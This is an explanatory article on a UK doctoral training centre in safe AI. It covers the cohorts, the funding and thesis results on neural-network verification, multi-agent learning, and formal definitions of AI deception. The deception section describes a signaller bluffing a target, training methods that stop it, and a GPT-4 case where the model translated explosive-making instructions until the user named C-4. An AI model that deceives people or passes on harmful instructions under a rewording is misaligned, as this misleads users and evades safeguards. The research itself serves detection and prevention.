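# The UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI: cohorts, theses and alumni

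## What is the centre, and who joined each year?

The UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted Artificial Intelligence (STAI CDT) is a four-year PhD programme that King's College London leads in partnership with Imperial College London. Its core funding comes from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that brings together the UK's seven research councils. The first students started in autumn 2019. The last intake the centre funded itself started in October 2023, and the places it has advertised since have had other funding.

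### How a CDT differs from an ordinary PhD

In an ordinary UK PhD, a student joins a department and works on one project with one or two supervisors, usually with little compulsory teaching. A Centre for Doctoral Training (CDT) admits students in yearly cohorts and trains each cohort together in one field. Universities also run Doctoral Training Partnerships, which take cohorts too, but the University of Bristol's *Doctoral training models explained* describes them as covering a broad range of subjects that the university chooses. A CDT's field is narrower, and the funder often influences the choice.

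When UKRI invited bids for new AI centres in 2023, it expected a CDT to have normally at least ten students a year, around 20 to 40 supervisors, assessed coursework as well as a thesis, and peer learning throughout the four years. It also asked centres to let students with other funding share the training. The STAI CDT has many such students, whom it calls "aligned", and they cause much of the confusion in its numbers.

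On its *Apply Now* page for 2024 entry, the STAI CDT required part-time students to spend at least half of full-time hours on the PhD, be in the department regularly and attend every compulsory event, including summer schools of three or four full days. It advised anyone who wanted to keep a full-time career to look at King's standard part-time PhD instead.

The centre awards no degrees. Students register at whichever of the two universities employs their lead supervisor, and that university awards the PhD.

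### The brief: safety through symbolic AI

King's announced the centre on 21 February 2019. King's College London's *King's to share in £100 million investment in AI* (2019) describes a plan for five cohorts over five years, with around 65 students in total. The centre was one of 16 AI centres that UKRI funded from 2018. UKRI's *How we work in artificial intelligence* lists them all, with subjects ranging from music at Queen Mary University of London to medical diagnosis at Leeds. The 16 centres shared £100 million of UKRI money and expected to train about 1,000 students over eight years, a little over 60 each, so the STAI CDT was of typical size. Judging by titles, the most similar centre was Bath's in Accountable, Responsible and Transparent AI, but King's and Imperial had committed to a method as well as a subject.

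The centre's method is symbolic AI, which means programs that hold their knowledge as explicit rules, logic or models that people can read and check. The centre at first called this "model-based AI", but the term on the STAI CDT's *PhD programme* page is now "symbolic AI", with the same definition. Neural networks, by contrast, learn from data by adjusting very large numbers of numerical weights. Suppose a hospital robot must never enter a closed ward. In a symbolic planner, that is a written rule, and a checking program can go through the plans the robot might make and prove that none of them breaks it. In a neural network, the same behaviour would be spread across the weights, with no single line to inspect. However, a proof about a model applies to the real world only as far as the model matches it.

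*UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe & Trusted AI* (December 2019), a King's College London flyer, defines the two terms in the centre's name. A system is safe when people can give some assurance that it behaves correctly, and trusted when the average user can have confidence in the system and its decisions. The research areas that King's announced at the launch follow from these definitions and include verification (proving that a system has a given property), automated planning, and computational argumentation, in which a program sets out reasons for and against a conclusion. Applicants could always propose machine learning, but the centre told those who did to be explicit about the symbolic part of their project and how it would make AI safer.

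Students start classes and research at the same time. According to the STAI CDT's *UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI Welcomes its Second Cohort* (2020), those who joined in October 2020 began with equality and diversity training, a five-part series on model-based techniques and a group project. In the second semester they had a journal club and training in responsible research and innovation, which means considering the social effects of research while doing it. Industrial partners supply some of the problems students work on. For example, the STAI CDT's *News* page describes a group project in which the 2019 cohort worked with Royal Mail on uses of AI and telemetry data. The programme moved online in 2020 because of the pandemic. In October 2022, the STAI CDT's *UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI Welcomes its fourth cohort* (2022) reported a return to in-person induction after "a couple of years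 online".

Michael Luck, a computer scientist at King's, was the founding director, with Alessio Lomuscio of Imperial as his deputy. On 12 April 2023 the STAI CDT (2023) announced that both were stepping down. Luck was leaving King's to become Deputy Vice-Chancellor and Provost at the University of Sussex; the centre gave no reason for Lomuscio's decision to step down. Elizabeth Black of King's, a co-director since 2019 in charge of the training programme, took over as director. Alessandra Russo of Imperial, who had managed Imperial's admissions and the centre's relations with industrial partners since 2021, became deputy. The STAI CDT's *People* page lists six founding directors as former members of the leadership team.

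### The cohorts

The centre announced the size of three intakes at the time: 11 students in October 2020, 14 in October 2022 and 20 in the STAI CDT's *UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI Welcomes its fifth cohort* (2023). The figures for the other years come from counting student profiles on its website. The STAI CDT page for 2019 has 11 names, the page for 2021 has 10, and two pages for 2024 have 12 and 4, for a total of 16. The first three people on the STAI CDT student list in September 2026 are not among those 16 and appear to have joined later.

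Alexander Manta also belongs to the 2019 cohort but has no profile on the 2019 page. SAIL, a research group at Imperial, welcomed Manta as a STAI CDT student in *Three new PhD students join the group!*, along with Henrik Aslund and Patrick Henriksen, who both have profiles on that page.

The project examples below come from the students' profiles and the centre's news. Some profiles are in lists that mix several years (STAI CDT has one for 2022 and 2023 and another that goes back to 2020), so the cohorts given here are based on the labels in the news items. One item puts Alexander Goodall in the 2023 cohort, but the centre was reporting his papers before that cohort arrived, so he must have joined in 2022. Aditi Ramaswamy's 2023 cohort is inferred from a prize for third-year students in 2026.

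| Entry year | Size | Source of the figure | Examples of projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 11 names, 12 with Manta | STAI CDT profiles; SAIL | Verifying neural networks (Henriksen); logical rules that explain a network's decisions (Sophia Kalanovska); AI that reasons about human values (Jazon Szabo) |
| 2020 | 11 | STAI CDT announcement, 27 October 2020 | Explaining dialogue systems through visualisation (Munkhtulga Battogtokh); incentives for cooperation between AI agents (Richard Willis); simulating fake news (Anna Gausen) |
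| 2021 | 10 names | STAI CDT profiles | Checking training data for bias, with argumentation as the basis for explanations (Madeleine Waller); mapping the arguments in ethical debates (Elfia Bezou-Vrakatseli) |
| 2022 | 14 | STAI CDT announcement, 7 October 2022 | Bias in knowledge graphs, which store facts as linked entries (Michelle Nwachukwu); agents that learn by watching others (Nathan Gavenski) |
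| 2023 | 20 | STAI CDT announcement, 6 October 2023 | Explaining why a network classes an image as a deepfake (Ramaswamy) |
| 2024 | 16 names, at least 3 of them aligned | STAI CDT and STAI CDT profiles | Robustness of large language models (Nathalie Kirch); logic that blocks unsafe actions by a learning agent (Omar Adalat) |
| After 2024 | 3 names, at least 1 aligned | STAI CDT list, September 2026 | Teenagers' privacy and safety with AI chatbots (Ina Kaleva) |

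The published figures for 2019 to 2023 add up to 66, almost exactly what King's had planned. This match is less reliable than it looks, because a profile page lists the people who had profiles when it was last edited, not necessarily everyone who enrolled. This could explain why Manta is missing, and could also mean that the count of 10 for 2021 is too low.

The announcements have the opposite weakness, since they cover everyone who arrived but omit who funded them. In October 2019 the STAI CDT (2019) promised to fund at least 12 students a year for the next four years. A year later, Francesca Toni (2020), in *At least 12 PhD studentships available*, made the same promise, again for "the next 4 years". Read literally, that would have extended funding to 2024 entry, but it seems more likely that nobody had updated the text. Albert Meroño Peñuela (2021), of King's, advertised about 12 funded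 places for 2022, and a year later Meroño Peñuela (2022) circulated a notice of 12 for October 2023. Fourteen people joined in 2022 and 20 in 2023.

Some of the surplus may be unfilled places carried forward from earlier years. Sixty-five students over five years is 13 a year. On the centre's own figures, the first three cohorts together fell seven short of that pace and the last two together exceeded it by eight. The same pattern would appear if several of the 20 were aligned students. The centre has published no breakdown that would show which explanation is right, and the forecast of around 65 remains the nearest thing to an official total of funded studentships.

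The centre reported that 41 students attended its annual retreat in July 2023, when its four cohorts totalled 46 on the published figures. It reported that 52 attended in July 2024, including aligned students. According to King's College London's advert for a 2025 place, *Participatory auditing of AI assistants for article generation*, the centre "currently supports more than 60 PhD students across five cohorts". By then the 2019 and 2020 cohorts had passed the end of their four funded years, so the figure probably includes either people who had finished or aligned students.

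### The end of funded recruitment and the STaR-AI bid

Funded recruitment ended with the October 2023 intake, the last of five planned cohorts. For 2024 the centre offered only aligned studentships, which are funded from other sources. There were at least four, all at King's, and BT and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council were jointly funding one of them. The centre expects aligned students to take part in the training like other students, and describes their experience as very similar.

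Sixteen people are named for 2024, far more than four, though the number of places was given as "at least four". Three of the 16 are certainly aligned: Stephen Asiedu and Gerrit Quaremba, according to their own profiles, and Israel Mason-Williams, according to a news item. How the other 13 are funded is not public. For 2025, the STAI CDT's *Apply Now* page listed one aligned place, starting in June, on a project about letting ordinary users audit AI systems for harm. The centre's own awards last four years, so the 2023 entrants have funding until autumn 2027.

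Black's team had tried to keep the centre going. In 2023 UKRI held a new competition in which existing centres had to compete on equal terms with new ones, and after panel meetings on 25 and 26 April UKRI (2023) invited 32 teams to submit full proposals. One of these, led by Black, was a group of six academics from King's and three from Imperial, who proposed a centre in Safe, Trusted and Responsible AI, or STaR-AI. They still argued that symbolic AI is particularly well suited to safety, but they now planned to train students equally in symbolic AI, data-driven methods and hybrids of the two, with more social science, law and philosophy. They also now defined trust as "well-placed confidence" in a system, whereas in 2019 it had been enough that the average user could have confidence in it.

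The STaR-AI bid failed. UKRI named the 12 centres that would share £117 million in November 2023, on the eve of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and King's was neither leader nor partner in any of them. UKRI gave no reasons for individual decisions. It still funded work on AI safety and responsibility, awarding York a centre in the safety assurance of autonomous systems and Edinburgh one in responsible language processing. Imperial won a centre in digital healthcare. King's College London has since reused the name STaR-AI for its own doctoral programme, which it presents as building on the STAI CDT. The programme draws on the informatics, digital humanities and law departments at King's.

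### From symbolic AI towards language models

The students' research topics show a shift similar to the one in the bid. Any count based on their profiles is rough, because the profiles are only a sentence or two long and people write them differently.

Students worked on neural networks from the start. Three of the 11 profiles from 2019 describe PhDs centred on them, each also involving symbolic or formal methods. Henriksen set out to verify networks, Kalanovska wanted logical rules that reproduce a network's behaviour closely enough to explain it, and Joseph Pober was trying to combine neural networks with symbolic AI. Logic was mostly a tool for checking the network. None of the 2019 or 2021 profiles mentions large language models, the networks trained on huge amounts of text that power chatbots.

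The entrants of 2022 and 2023 still joined on the centre's original terms. Among them, Gabriel Freedman combines language models with argumentation frameworks, which map which claims attack or support which others. Alexander Rader works on teaching neural networks to reason logically. Other entrants' projects have little to do with neural networks or logical reasoning. Alexander Konev, for example, studies how to divide goods fairly between selfish agents.

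By 2024 the balance has shifted. Three of the 16 profiles name large language models, and a fourth concerns other large generative models. Kirch and Mason-Williams work on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network by taking apart its internal computations and needs no symbolic model. At least five of the 16 profiles still describe logic, structured knowledge or a hybrid method. Basak Kocaoglu, for example, is building a logical framework for reward hacking, where an AI system finds a loophole in its goal and scores well without doing what its designers wanted.

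Some of this change may come from the funding. Whoever pays for an aligned student has a say in the topic, so the 2024 profiles reflect funders' priorities as well as the centre's. The projects that supervisors offered for 2024 were also varied. Only three of the 23 titles mention language models, and others cover robotics, causal reasoning and drug-delivering nanobots. At least one project, on protecting private data inside neural networks, has no obvious symbolic component, despite the centre's advice to applicants.

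Entry profiles also don't show what students did after they joined. Shahin Honarvar joined in 2021 to work on testing machine learning systems, and by 2025 he was presenting a method for testing language models that write code. Lennart Wachowiak and Peter Tisnikar, from the same cohort, came to study how robots explain themselves and adapt to their users. At the 2024 retreat they ran the workshop on language models as decision makers.

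## What did the theses on verifying and explaining AI systems find?

The STAI CDT's *Theses* page lists ten students who have passed their viva, the oral examination for a UK PhD, with theses dated from 2023 to 2025. Six of the theses are mainly about how AI systems work and whether anyone can guarantee or explain what they do. The page links to the full text of only two of the ten, by Patrick Henriksen and Aamal Hussain, both about guarantees. Henriksen worked on proving that small changes to a neural network's input cannot change its answer. Hussain studied when a group of programs that learn from each other's behaviour will reach a stable state.

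### Proving that a network is robust

Henriksen was the centre's first graduate. In an interview with the STAI CDT (2023), he said that his thesis, *Robust Neural Networks: Verification, Training, and Repair*, proposes methods for proving that networks are robust, training them to be more robust, and repairing unwanted behaviour after training. His verification papers explain how such proofs work.

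A network that correctly classes a photo as a cat is "locally robust" around that photo if "cat" still gets the highest score for every image made by lightening or darkening each pixel by up to some small amount, ε. Testing can't establish this, because there are far too many such images to try and, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) point out in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, a test checks one input at a time.

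A verifier covers the whole range of inputs by calculating bounds. Most of the networks in this work are built from ReLU neurons, which add up their weighted inputs and replace a negative total with zero. Given the lowest and highest value of each pixel, the verifier calculates the lowest and highest value of each neuron in the first layer, then the second, and so on to the output. If the lowest possible score for "cat" is above the highest possible score for every other label, this proves that the network will classify every image in the range as a cat.

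These bounds are often too loose. Suppose a network computes f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), x can be anything from 1 to 2, and we want to prove that f is always positive. The first term lies between 1 and 2, and the second between 0.5 and 1.5. If the verifier treats them as separate intervals, the difference could be anything from 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 to 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, and the proof fails. But −0.5 would require x to be 1 in the first term and 2 in the second. A better verifier keeps each neuron's value as a formula in x. Both neurons have positive inputs throughout the range, so ReLU changes nothing and f = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5, which proves that f is always positive.

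Keeping the formula is harder when a neuron's input might be either negative or positive. If x now runs from 0 to 2, the second neuron's input, x − 0.5, runs from −0.5 to 1.5, so no single straight-line formula describes its output. To prove that f stays below 0.6, Henriksen's verifier would bound the output between two parallel lines, the lower of which is 0.75(x − 0.5). This makes f at most x − 0.75(x − 0.5), or 0.25x + 0.375, which reaches 0.875 at x = 2. That is too high for the proof, although f is actually only 0.5 there.

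The verifier then splits the problem at the point where the neuron switches on. When x is below 0.5, the neuron is off and f = x, which is less than 0.5. When x is 0.5 or more, the neuron is on and f = 0.5. The two cases cover the whole range and f stays below 0.6 in both, so the proof succeeds.

### Henriksen's results

Henriksen and Lomuscio built these steps into a tool called VeriNet, which they described in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search*, presented at the ECAI conference in 2020. VeriNet first calculates bounds, then uses a standard solver to look for an input that the network might misclassify if the bounds were exact. If no such input exists for any wrong class, the network is safe. Otherwise, VeriNet runs the input through the real network to check whether it is actually misclassified. If it isn't, VeriNet searches nearby, repeatedly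 adjusting the input to shrink the correct class's lead. If this search also fails, VeriNet splits the neuron whose approximation adds most to the uncertainty in the output and starts again on each half.

Given enough time, this procedure settles any question of local robustness for a ReLU network, because once it has split every neuron there is nothing left to approximate. But splitting N neurons can produce up to 2^N cases. For the largest network in the paper, which has 56,384 neurons, that number has almost 17,000 digits. In practice, a verifier finishes only if splitting a tiny fraction of the neurons is enough.

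Henriksen and Lomuscio compared VeriNet with Neurify, an earlier tool, on three small networks that classify handwritten digits. In 453 cases a small change altered the answer. VeriNet found each of these counterexamples in under a second, while Neurify reached its one-hour limit on several. Almost all of that gain came from the search step, since VeriNet had to split neurons in only one of the 453 cases. For networks that were safe but needed splitting, VeriNet was mostly about ten times faster.

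The 56,384-neuron network sorts small colour photos into ten classes and gets 85.56% of them right. VeriNet had an hour for each of 50 images at each size of change:

| Largest change per pixel (ε) | Proved safe | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 49 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 43 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 37 | 9 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 13 | 37 |
| 1 | 0 | 23 | 27 |

As far as Henriksen and Lomuscio knew, this was the largest network verified by any complete method, meaning one that always reaches an answer if given enough time. But the changes to the photos were tiny. The paper appears to measure them on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. If so, VeriNet could not prove the network safe for any of the photos against changes of half a step, which is less than an ordinary image file can record. The proofs also cover only small changes to those particular photos, not new photos.

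The next paper, Henriksen and Lomuscio's *DEEPSPLIT* (2021), improved the choice of neurons to split. Splitting a neuron removes its own approximation error, which VeriNet already took into account. It also tightens the bounds on neurons in later layers, some of which may then not need splitting. The new method estimated this indirect effect as well. The resulting tool was roughly 10 to 100 times faster than the best existing ones and timed out on 21–34% fewer problems. It could also check properties other than robustness, such as those of a well-known set of collision-avoidance networks for aircraft.

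Another approach is to change the network instead of the verifier. Patrick Henriksen argues for parametric ReLUs, which multiply negative inputs by an adjustable number rather than replacing them with zero (STAI CDT, *Patrick Henriksen presents paper, 'Verification-friendly Networks'*, 2023). If that number is close to 1, the neuron's output is almost a straight line, so the verifier has little to approximate.

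### What verifiers can do now

Verifiers have improved a lot since then. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) compare 13 tools on shared problems and hardware. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses the same basic methods as VeriNet, bounds and splitting, but runs them on graphics processors (GPUs), which can handle thousands of cases in parallel. It solved all 18 problems on an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though some of those problems allowed only a single pixel to change. The runner-up, Vibecheck, was close behind. Its developers describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning they had AI write the code.

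A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. One 2026 benchmark uses much smaller networks that their developers had trained to be robust and easier to verify, yet the best tool solved only 38 of its 60 problems (63%). Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen had picked many of these problems because they were hard, so verifiers generally do better than this on such networks. He drew them from a set of 60,000 problems. α,β-CROWN ran out of time on about 5% of that full set, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem.

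These networks also lose accuracy as they are made more robust. One of them classifies the same kind of small colour photos as Henriksen's network. It gets 83.5% of test images right, and for 66.0% the verifier can prove that it stays right when each pixel changes by up to two brightness steps. A network of the same design made to withstand changes of up to eight steps gets only 57.2% right and is provably robust on 35.5%. A manufacturer would have to decide whether the guarantee is worth the loss of accuracy.

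Much larger networks are hard to verify because of the number of cases and the memory required. Checking the robustness of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Standard tools also need a network's weights and the verifier's own calculations to fit on one GPU, and a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons takes up about 4 GB before verification begins. Vorobyov and Ilyushin spread the weights over two GPUs and cut peak memory by 34–39% on wide networks, with exactly the same bounds. When they added splitting, however, most of the memory was taken up by the adjustable values that the verifier keeps for each neuron, which spreading the weights does not reduce.

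Language models pose a further problem because words don't change by degrees as pixels do, so small changes to a text can't be described by numerical ranges like those used for images. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length, and that a verifier limited to querying the model from outside may have to try them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words or word pieces, there are about 10^47 texts ten pieces long. For a proof to be practical, the set of texts needs some structure that the verifier can use, such as a formal grammar.

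The 2026 competition included a text benchmark, in which a language model turns each sentence into numbers. The tools verify only the small classifier that takes those numbers as input, which has 128 neurons in its hidden layer. The two best tools settled all 1,080 problems and found that the classifier was not robust in 662 of them. These results are hard to interpret because each counterexample is a list of numbers, and there may be no real sentence that produces it.

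The verifiers themselves may also be unreliable. Henriksen and Lomuscio acknowledged that VeriNet's proofs do not account for computer rounding errors, though they knew of no case where this had mattered. Ordinary bugs may be a bigger problem. In the main part of the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a required counterexample. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 such answers, while the winner gave one and Vibecheck gave none.

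Some benchmarks would not catch such mistakes. On one with small vision transformers (image networks with an architecture like a language model's), a tool called ACT declared all 200 cases safe, while α,β-CROWN declared 123 safe. The benchmark's designers had removed nearly all the cases with known counterexamples, so a tool that wrongly called everything safe would also have scored close to 100%. ACT's result may still be a real advance. Ladner and colleagues want to eventually require verifiers to output proofs that other programs can check.

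Testing is the main alternative for systems too large to verify. Shahin Honarvar used it in Turbulence, a benchmark for language models that write code. Turbulence gives a model many slightly different versions of the same programming problem and runs tests on each answer. If a model solves most versions but fails on a few, it has a gap that testing a single version would probably miss. This method works on models of any size because it doesn't require looking inside them, but a model that passes every version tested could still fail on another.

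### When learning agents settle down

Hussain's thesis (the centre's list spells the name "Hussein"), which Imperial awarded in 2024, is about several AI systems learning at once. When shops let algorithms set their prices, for example, the algorithms adapt to one another. Prices might settle, cycle or fluctuate chaotically, and it is hard to call a system safe if nobody can predict which will happen.

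Hussain, in *Asymptotic convergence and performance of multi-agent Q-learning dynamics*, studied a classic model of such learning. In Q-learning, an agent estimates how well each of its actions pays and chooses the better ones more often, while still trying the others. In the standard mathematical version, the probability pᵢ that an agent chooses action i changes at the rate

dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ [ (rᵢ − r̄) + T (Σⱼ pⱼ ln pⱼ − ln pᵢ) ]

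Here rᵢ is the current payoff of action i and r̄ is the agent's average payoff, so the first part of the bracket makes actions with above-average payoffs more common. The second part makes rare actions more common, even if their payoffs are low. The exploration rate T sets the balance between the two.

The probabilities stop changing when each pᵢ is proportional to e^(rᵢ/T). If every agent is at such a point, they are in a "quantal response equilibrium", in which better actions are more likely but no action is ruled out. An agent choosing between two actions with rewards of 1 and 0 picks the better one 73% of the time when T = 1, but only 52% of the time when T = 10.

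Outside simple two-player games, the agents may not reach an equilibrium. *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-Learning Dynamics* (2023), a paper with the same title as the thesis, gives a condition that applies to any game: if the agents explore enough, they will converge to a single equilibrium. However, the amount of exploration needed increases with the number of agents. Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players*, note that large groups might need enormous exploration rates, and that earlier research had found chaos to be more likely in large groups that explore little.

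They got round this by looking at who interacts with whom. In a simple game, for example, each agent chooses red or blue and earns one point for every neighbour who chooses the same colour. If each agent has d neighbours, the equation above gives a single equilibrium only when T is at least d/2. Below that, the group can also settle mostly on red or mostly on blue. With 100 agents who all interact, d is 99 and T must be at least 49.5. In a ring where each agent interacts only with the two beside it, T = 1 is enough, whether there are 100 agents or a million.

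Hussain proved conditions of this kind for network games. The conditions depend on the payoffs and the structure of the network. In a statistical analysis of the average behaviour of such games, Hussain also found that stability depends on how connected the network is and not directly on the total number of agents. *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning* (2023), which the STAI CDT partly funded, includes simulations that measure where learning becomes unstable as the number of agents grows. Limiting how many others each agent interacts with could therefore help designers keep a very large system predictable.

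The single equilibrium that high exploration guarantees can still be a poor outcome. In the colour game, everyone picks at random and matches only half their neighbours, whereas nearly everyone would match if they explored less and all settled on red. Hussain's thesis also found that, in some cases, agents may earn more in total if their learning never settles. Hussain showed that when learning doesn't settle, the agents' behaviour in network games still ends up within some distance of an equilibrium, and that this distance depends on the connections, the payoffs and the exploration rates. That weaker guarantee may be more useful in practice, since it doesn't require agents to explore so much that they ignore their own goals.

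### Explanations, causes and symbols

The centre's list gives titles and years for the other four technical theses but doesn't summarise their results. Fabrizio Russo's *Causal Discovery for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is about inferring causes from data. An AI system can learn that umbrellas and wet streets go together without learning that banning umbrellas wouldn't make the streets any drier. Russo has also worked on combining causal discovery with computational argumentation. They seem well suited to each other because statistical tests on limited data often point to conflicting causes.

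Nandi Schoots's *Untangling Neural Networks* (2025) and Sophia Kalanovska's *Generating Faithful and Interpretable Explanations of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) both study neural networks themselves. The two aims in Kalanovska's title often conflict. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the network computes, and interpretable if a person can follow it. A complete list of the network's weights would be perfectly faithful but impossible for a person to follow, while a short rule might be easy to read but wrong about many of the network's decisions.

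Joseph Pober's *Towards Neuro-Symbolic Symbol Grounding* (2024) concerns how a symbol in a program comes to refer to something in the world, a problem that underlies the centre's whole symbolic approach. A proof that the hospital robot's planner follows its rule would protect people only if the robot could tell from its camera which wards are closed. A neural network usually does that recognition.

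## What did the theses on deception, values and social harm find?

The other four theses on the STAI CDT's list are about AI systems that interact with people. Francis Rhys Ward wrote on deception, Anna Gausen on social media, Jazon Szabo on moral uncertainty and Hana Kopecka on explanations. Mackenzie Jorgensen's thesis shares this theme but is not on the list, although King's awarded her PhD on 1 July 2025. It is about what happens to borrowers when a bank makes its lending model "fair".

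### Defining deception

Ward's thesis is *AI Deception: Formalising and Evaluating Deception in AI Agents* (2025). He told Imperial College London that his master's project there had combined computational argumentation with learning from human feedback, and that he had moved on to manipulation and deception for his PhD. This work addresses the worry that a program with a goal may learn to deceive people because deception helps it reach that goal. *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, by Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, begins by defining the incentive to deceive.

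*Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) then defined deception itself. The three developed the approach further with Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind in *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2023. They started from a definition in philosophy, in which deceiving people means intentionally causing them to have a false belief that you don't hold yourself. This definition depends on belief and intention, and researchers disagree about whether AI systems have either, so Ward defined both by behaviour.

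The definitions apply to a structural causal game, a framework that *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) sets out. It is a diagram of a game's chance events and the players' decisions and payoffs, with arrows showing what affects what and what each player can see. Because the arrows stand for causes, a researcher can change one part of the game, for example by letting a player see a hidden fact, and work out what the player would then do.

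In such a game, a signaller S deceives a target T about a claim if:

1. S intends to bring about T's decision;
2. T believes the claim, and the claim is false;
3. S does not believe the claim.

A player believes a claim if it acts as though it knew the claim was true, and would have acted differently had it known the claim was false. It intends an outcome if that outcome was its reason for acting, meaning it would have been content to do something else had the outcome been certain anyway.

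Ward and colleagues' main example is a war game between a signaller and a target. The signaller is strong 90% of the time and weak 10% of the time, and only the signaller knows which. It either defends or retreats, and the target sees this before deciding whether to attack. The signaller gets 2 points for not being attacked, plus 1 point for defending if strong or retreating if weak. The target gets 1 point for attacking a weak signaller or leaving a strong one alone.

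In one stable outcome, the signaller always defends and the target attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak signaller gets 2 points by bluffing but only 1 by retreating, because the target would then attack. Every signaller defends, so the target learns nothing from seeing a defence. Its best choice is to hold back, which is right 90% of the time.

When the signaller is weak, this is deception. The target holds back, as it would if it knew the signaller was strong, but it would attack if it knew the truth, so it falsely believes the signaller is strong. The signaller intends the target to hold back, because a weak signaller would retreat and get 3 points if there were no danger of attack.

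The third condition also holds, because the signaller defends whether it is strong or weak. Its behaviour doesn't depend on the claim "I am strong", so by Ward's definition it doesn't believe the claim. Even a signaller that can see it is strong doesn't believe the claim under this definition. "Belief" here is closer to "what a player acts on" than to the everyday meaning.

The conditions also exclude honest mistakes. A tennis umpire who mistakenly calls a ball in gives the player a false belief, but the umpire also believes it, so the third condition fails. A submarine that sends the true location of a minefield over a noisy channel may mislead the receiver, but only unintentionally.

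### Training a program not to deceive

This definition is exact enough for a computer to check, at least in a small game. In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) used it to compare two ways of training an honest signaller.

The first method, path-specific objectives, removes the arrow from the signaller's action to the target's decision during training, so the signaller has nothing to gain from influencing the target. The second method, shielding, leaves the game unchanged but tests each better strategy the signaller finds. If the strategy is deceptive, the signaller keeps its previous safe strategy.

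In the war game, both methods produced the best honest strategy, which is to defend when strong and retreat when weak. Honesty lowers the signaller's average score only slightly here, from 2.9 points to 2.8.

The methods gave different results in the second game. The signaller sees a number (0, 1 or 2) and sends a message, and the target bets on what the number is. The signaller usually gains when the target is right, but one time in ten it gains more from a particular wrong bet. The target should trust the messages even if the signaller lies on those occasions, since it will still be right 90% of the time, compared with 33% if it guesses. With the arrow removed, the signaller could not gain from any message, so it learned nothing. With shielding, it learned to report the number honestly every time.

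The first method is therefore too blunt for a program meant to inform or teach people. But shielding needs a safe strategy to start from, and the check in this study covered every possible situation. The second game has only six, but a realistic problem could have far too many to check. Sahbane and colleagues also fixed the target's strategy in advance, whereas real people might stop trusting a signaller they had caught lying.

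### Can behaviour reveal an intention?

One objection is that behaviour may not show what a system believes or intends, which Ward and colleagues listed as a limitation in 2023. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues discussed intention at greater length in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) and repaired the definition.

The 2023 version assumed that a player intends the best possible outcome of whatever it influences. Suppose a video app's algorithm tries to maximise viewing time, and the best outcome for it is that the user falls asleep with the app running. The algorithm can't make this happen, yet under the old rule it is the outcome that the algorithm intends. The new definition compares the player's strategy with an alternative. The player intended an outcome if

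expected payoff of its strategy ≤ expected payoff of the alternative, with the outcome guaranteed

and if no smaller guarantee would have been enough. In the war game, always defending earns 2.9 points on average and the honest strategy 2.8. If the target were certain not to attack a weak signaller, honesty would earn 3. So the signaller intends to prevent an attack, but only when it is weak, because a strong signaller needs no such guarantee.

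This calculation requires knowing what the player wants and how it sees the world. For real systems, Ward and colleagues use a behavioural version, in which they make the outcome certain and see whether the system changes what it does. In the video game CoinRun, researchers trained a program on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they placed a coin directly in front of it, the program continued to the end of the level, so getting the coin had not been its reason for going there. A program trained with coins in varied places did respond to the change.

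Ward and colleagues also applied the test to OpenAI's language model GPT-4. A user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to get emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By the test's definition, GPT-4 had therefore intended its first answer to get the user help.

The test gave a misleading result in another example. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4." According to the test, this implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, and so had no such intention. Alternatively, it may have recognised them all along, and the new wording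 led it to put avoiding harm ahead of being helpful. A further test, in which the user names C-4 without claiming to know how to make it, might help to distinguish between these explanations.

In reply to the general objection, Ward argues that a behavioural definition of belief is the useful one in a game where players try to influence each other, because what matters there is what a player acts on. Ward and colleagues also proved that the behavioural test for intention agrees with the definition based on the system's own beliefs and goals if the system always finds the best strategy, however its environment changes, and changes strategy only when it gains by doing so. They argue that GPT-4 comes close enough to meeting this condition for the test to be useful, but say it is unclear how far language models meet it. The proof therefore supports the test best for capable, consistent systems.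 If a model reacts to small changes in wording, one changed answer is weak evidence of intention.

### When a fair loan does harm

A lending model can harm people without deceiving anyone, by approving loans that they can't repay. Jorgensen, Richert and colleagues (2023), in *Not So Fair*, took their main figures from earlier work by Lydia Liu and colleagues: repaying a loan adds 75 points to the borrower's credit score, and defaulting takes away 150. If the chance of repayment is p, the expected change is

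75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150

which is positive only when p is more than two thirds. A borrower with an even chance of repaying loses 37.5 points on average, although the bank's records show a successful application.

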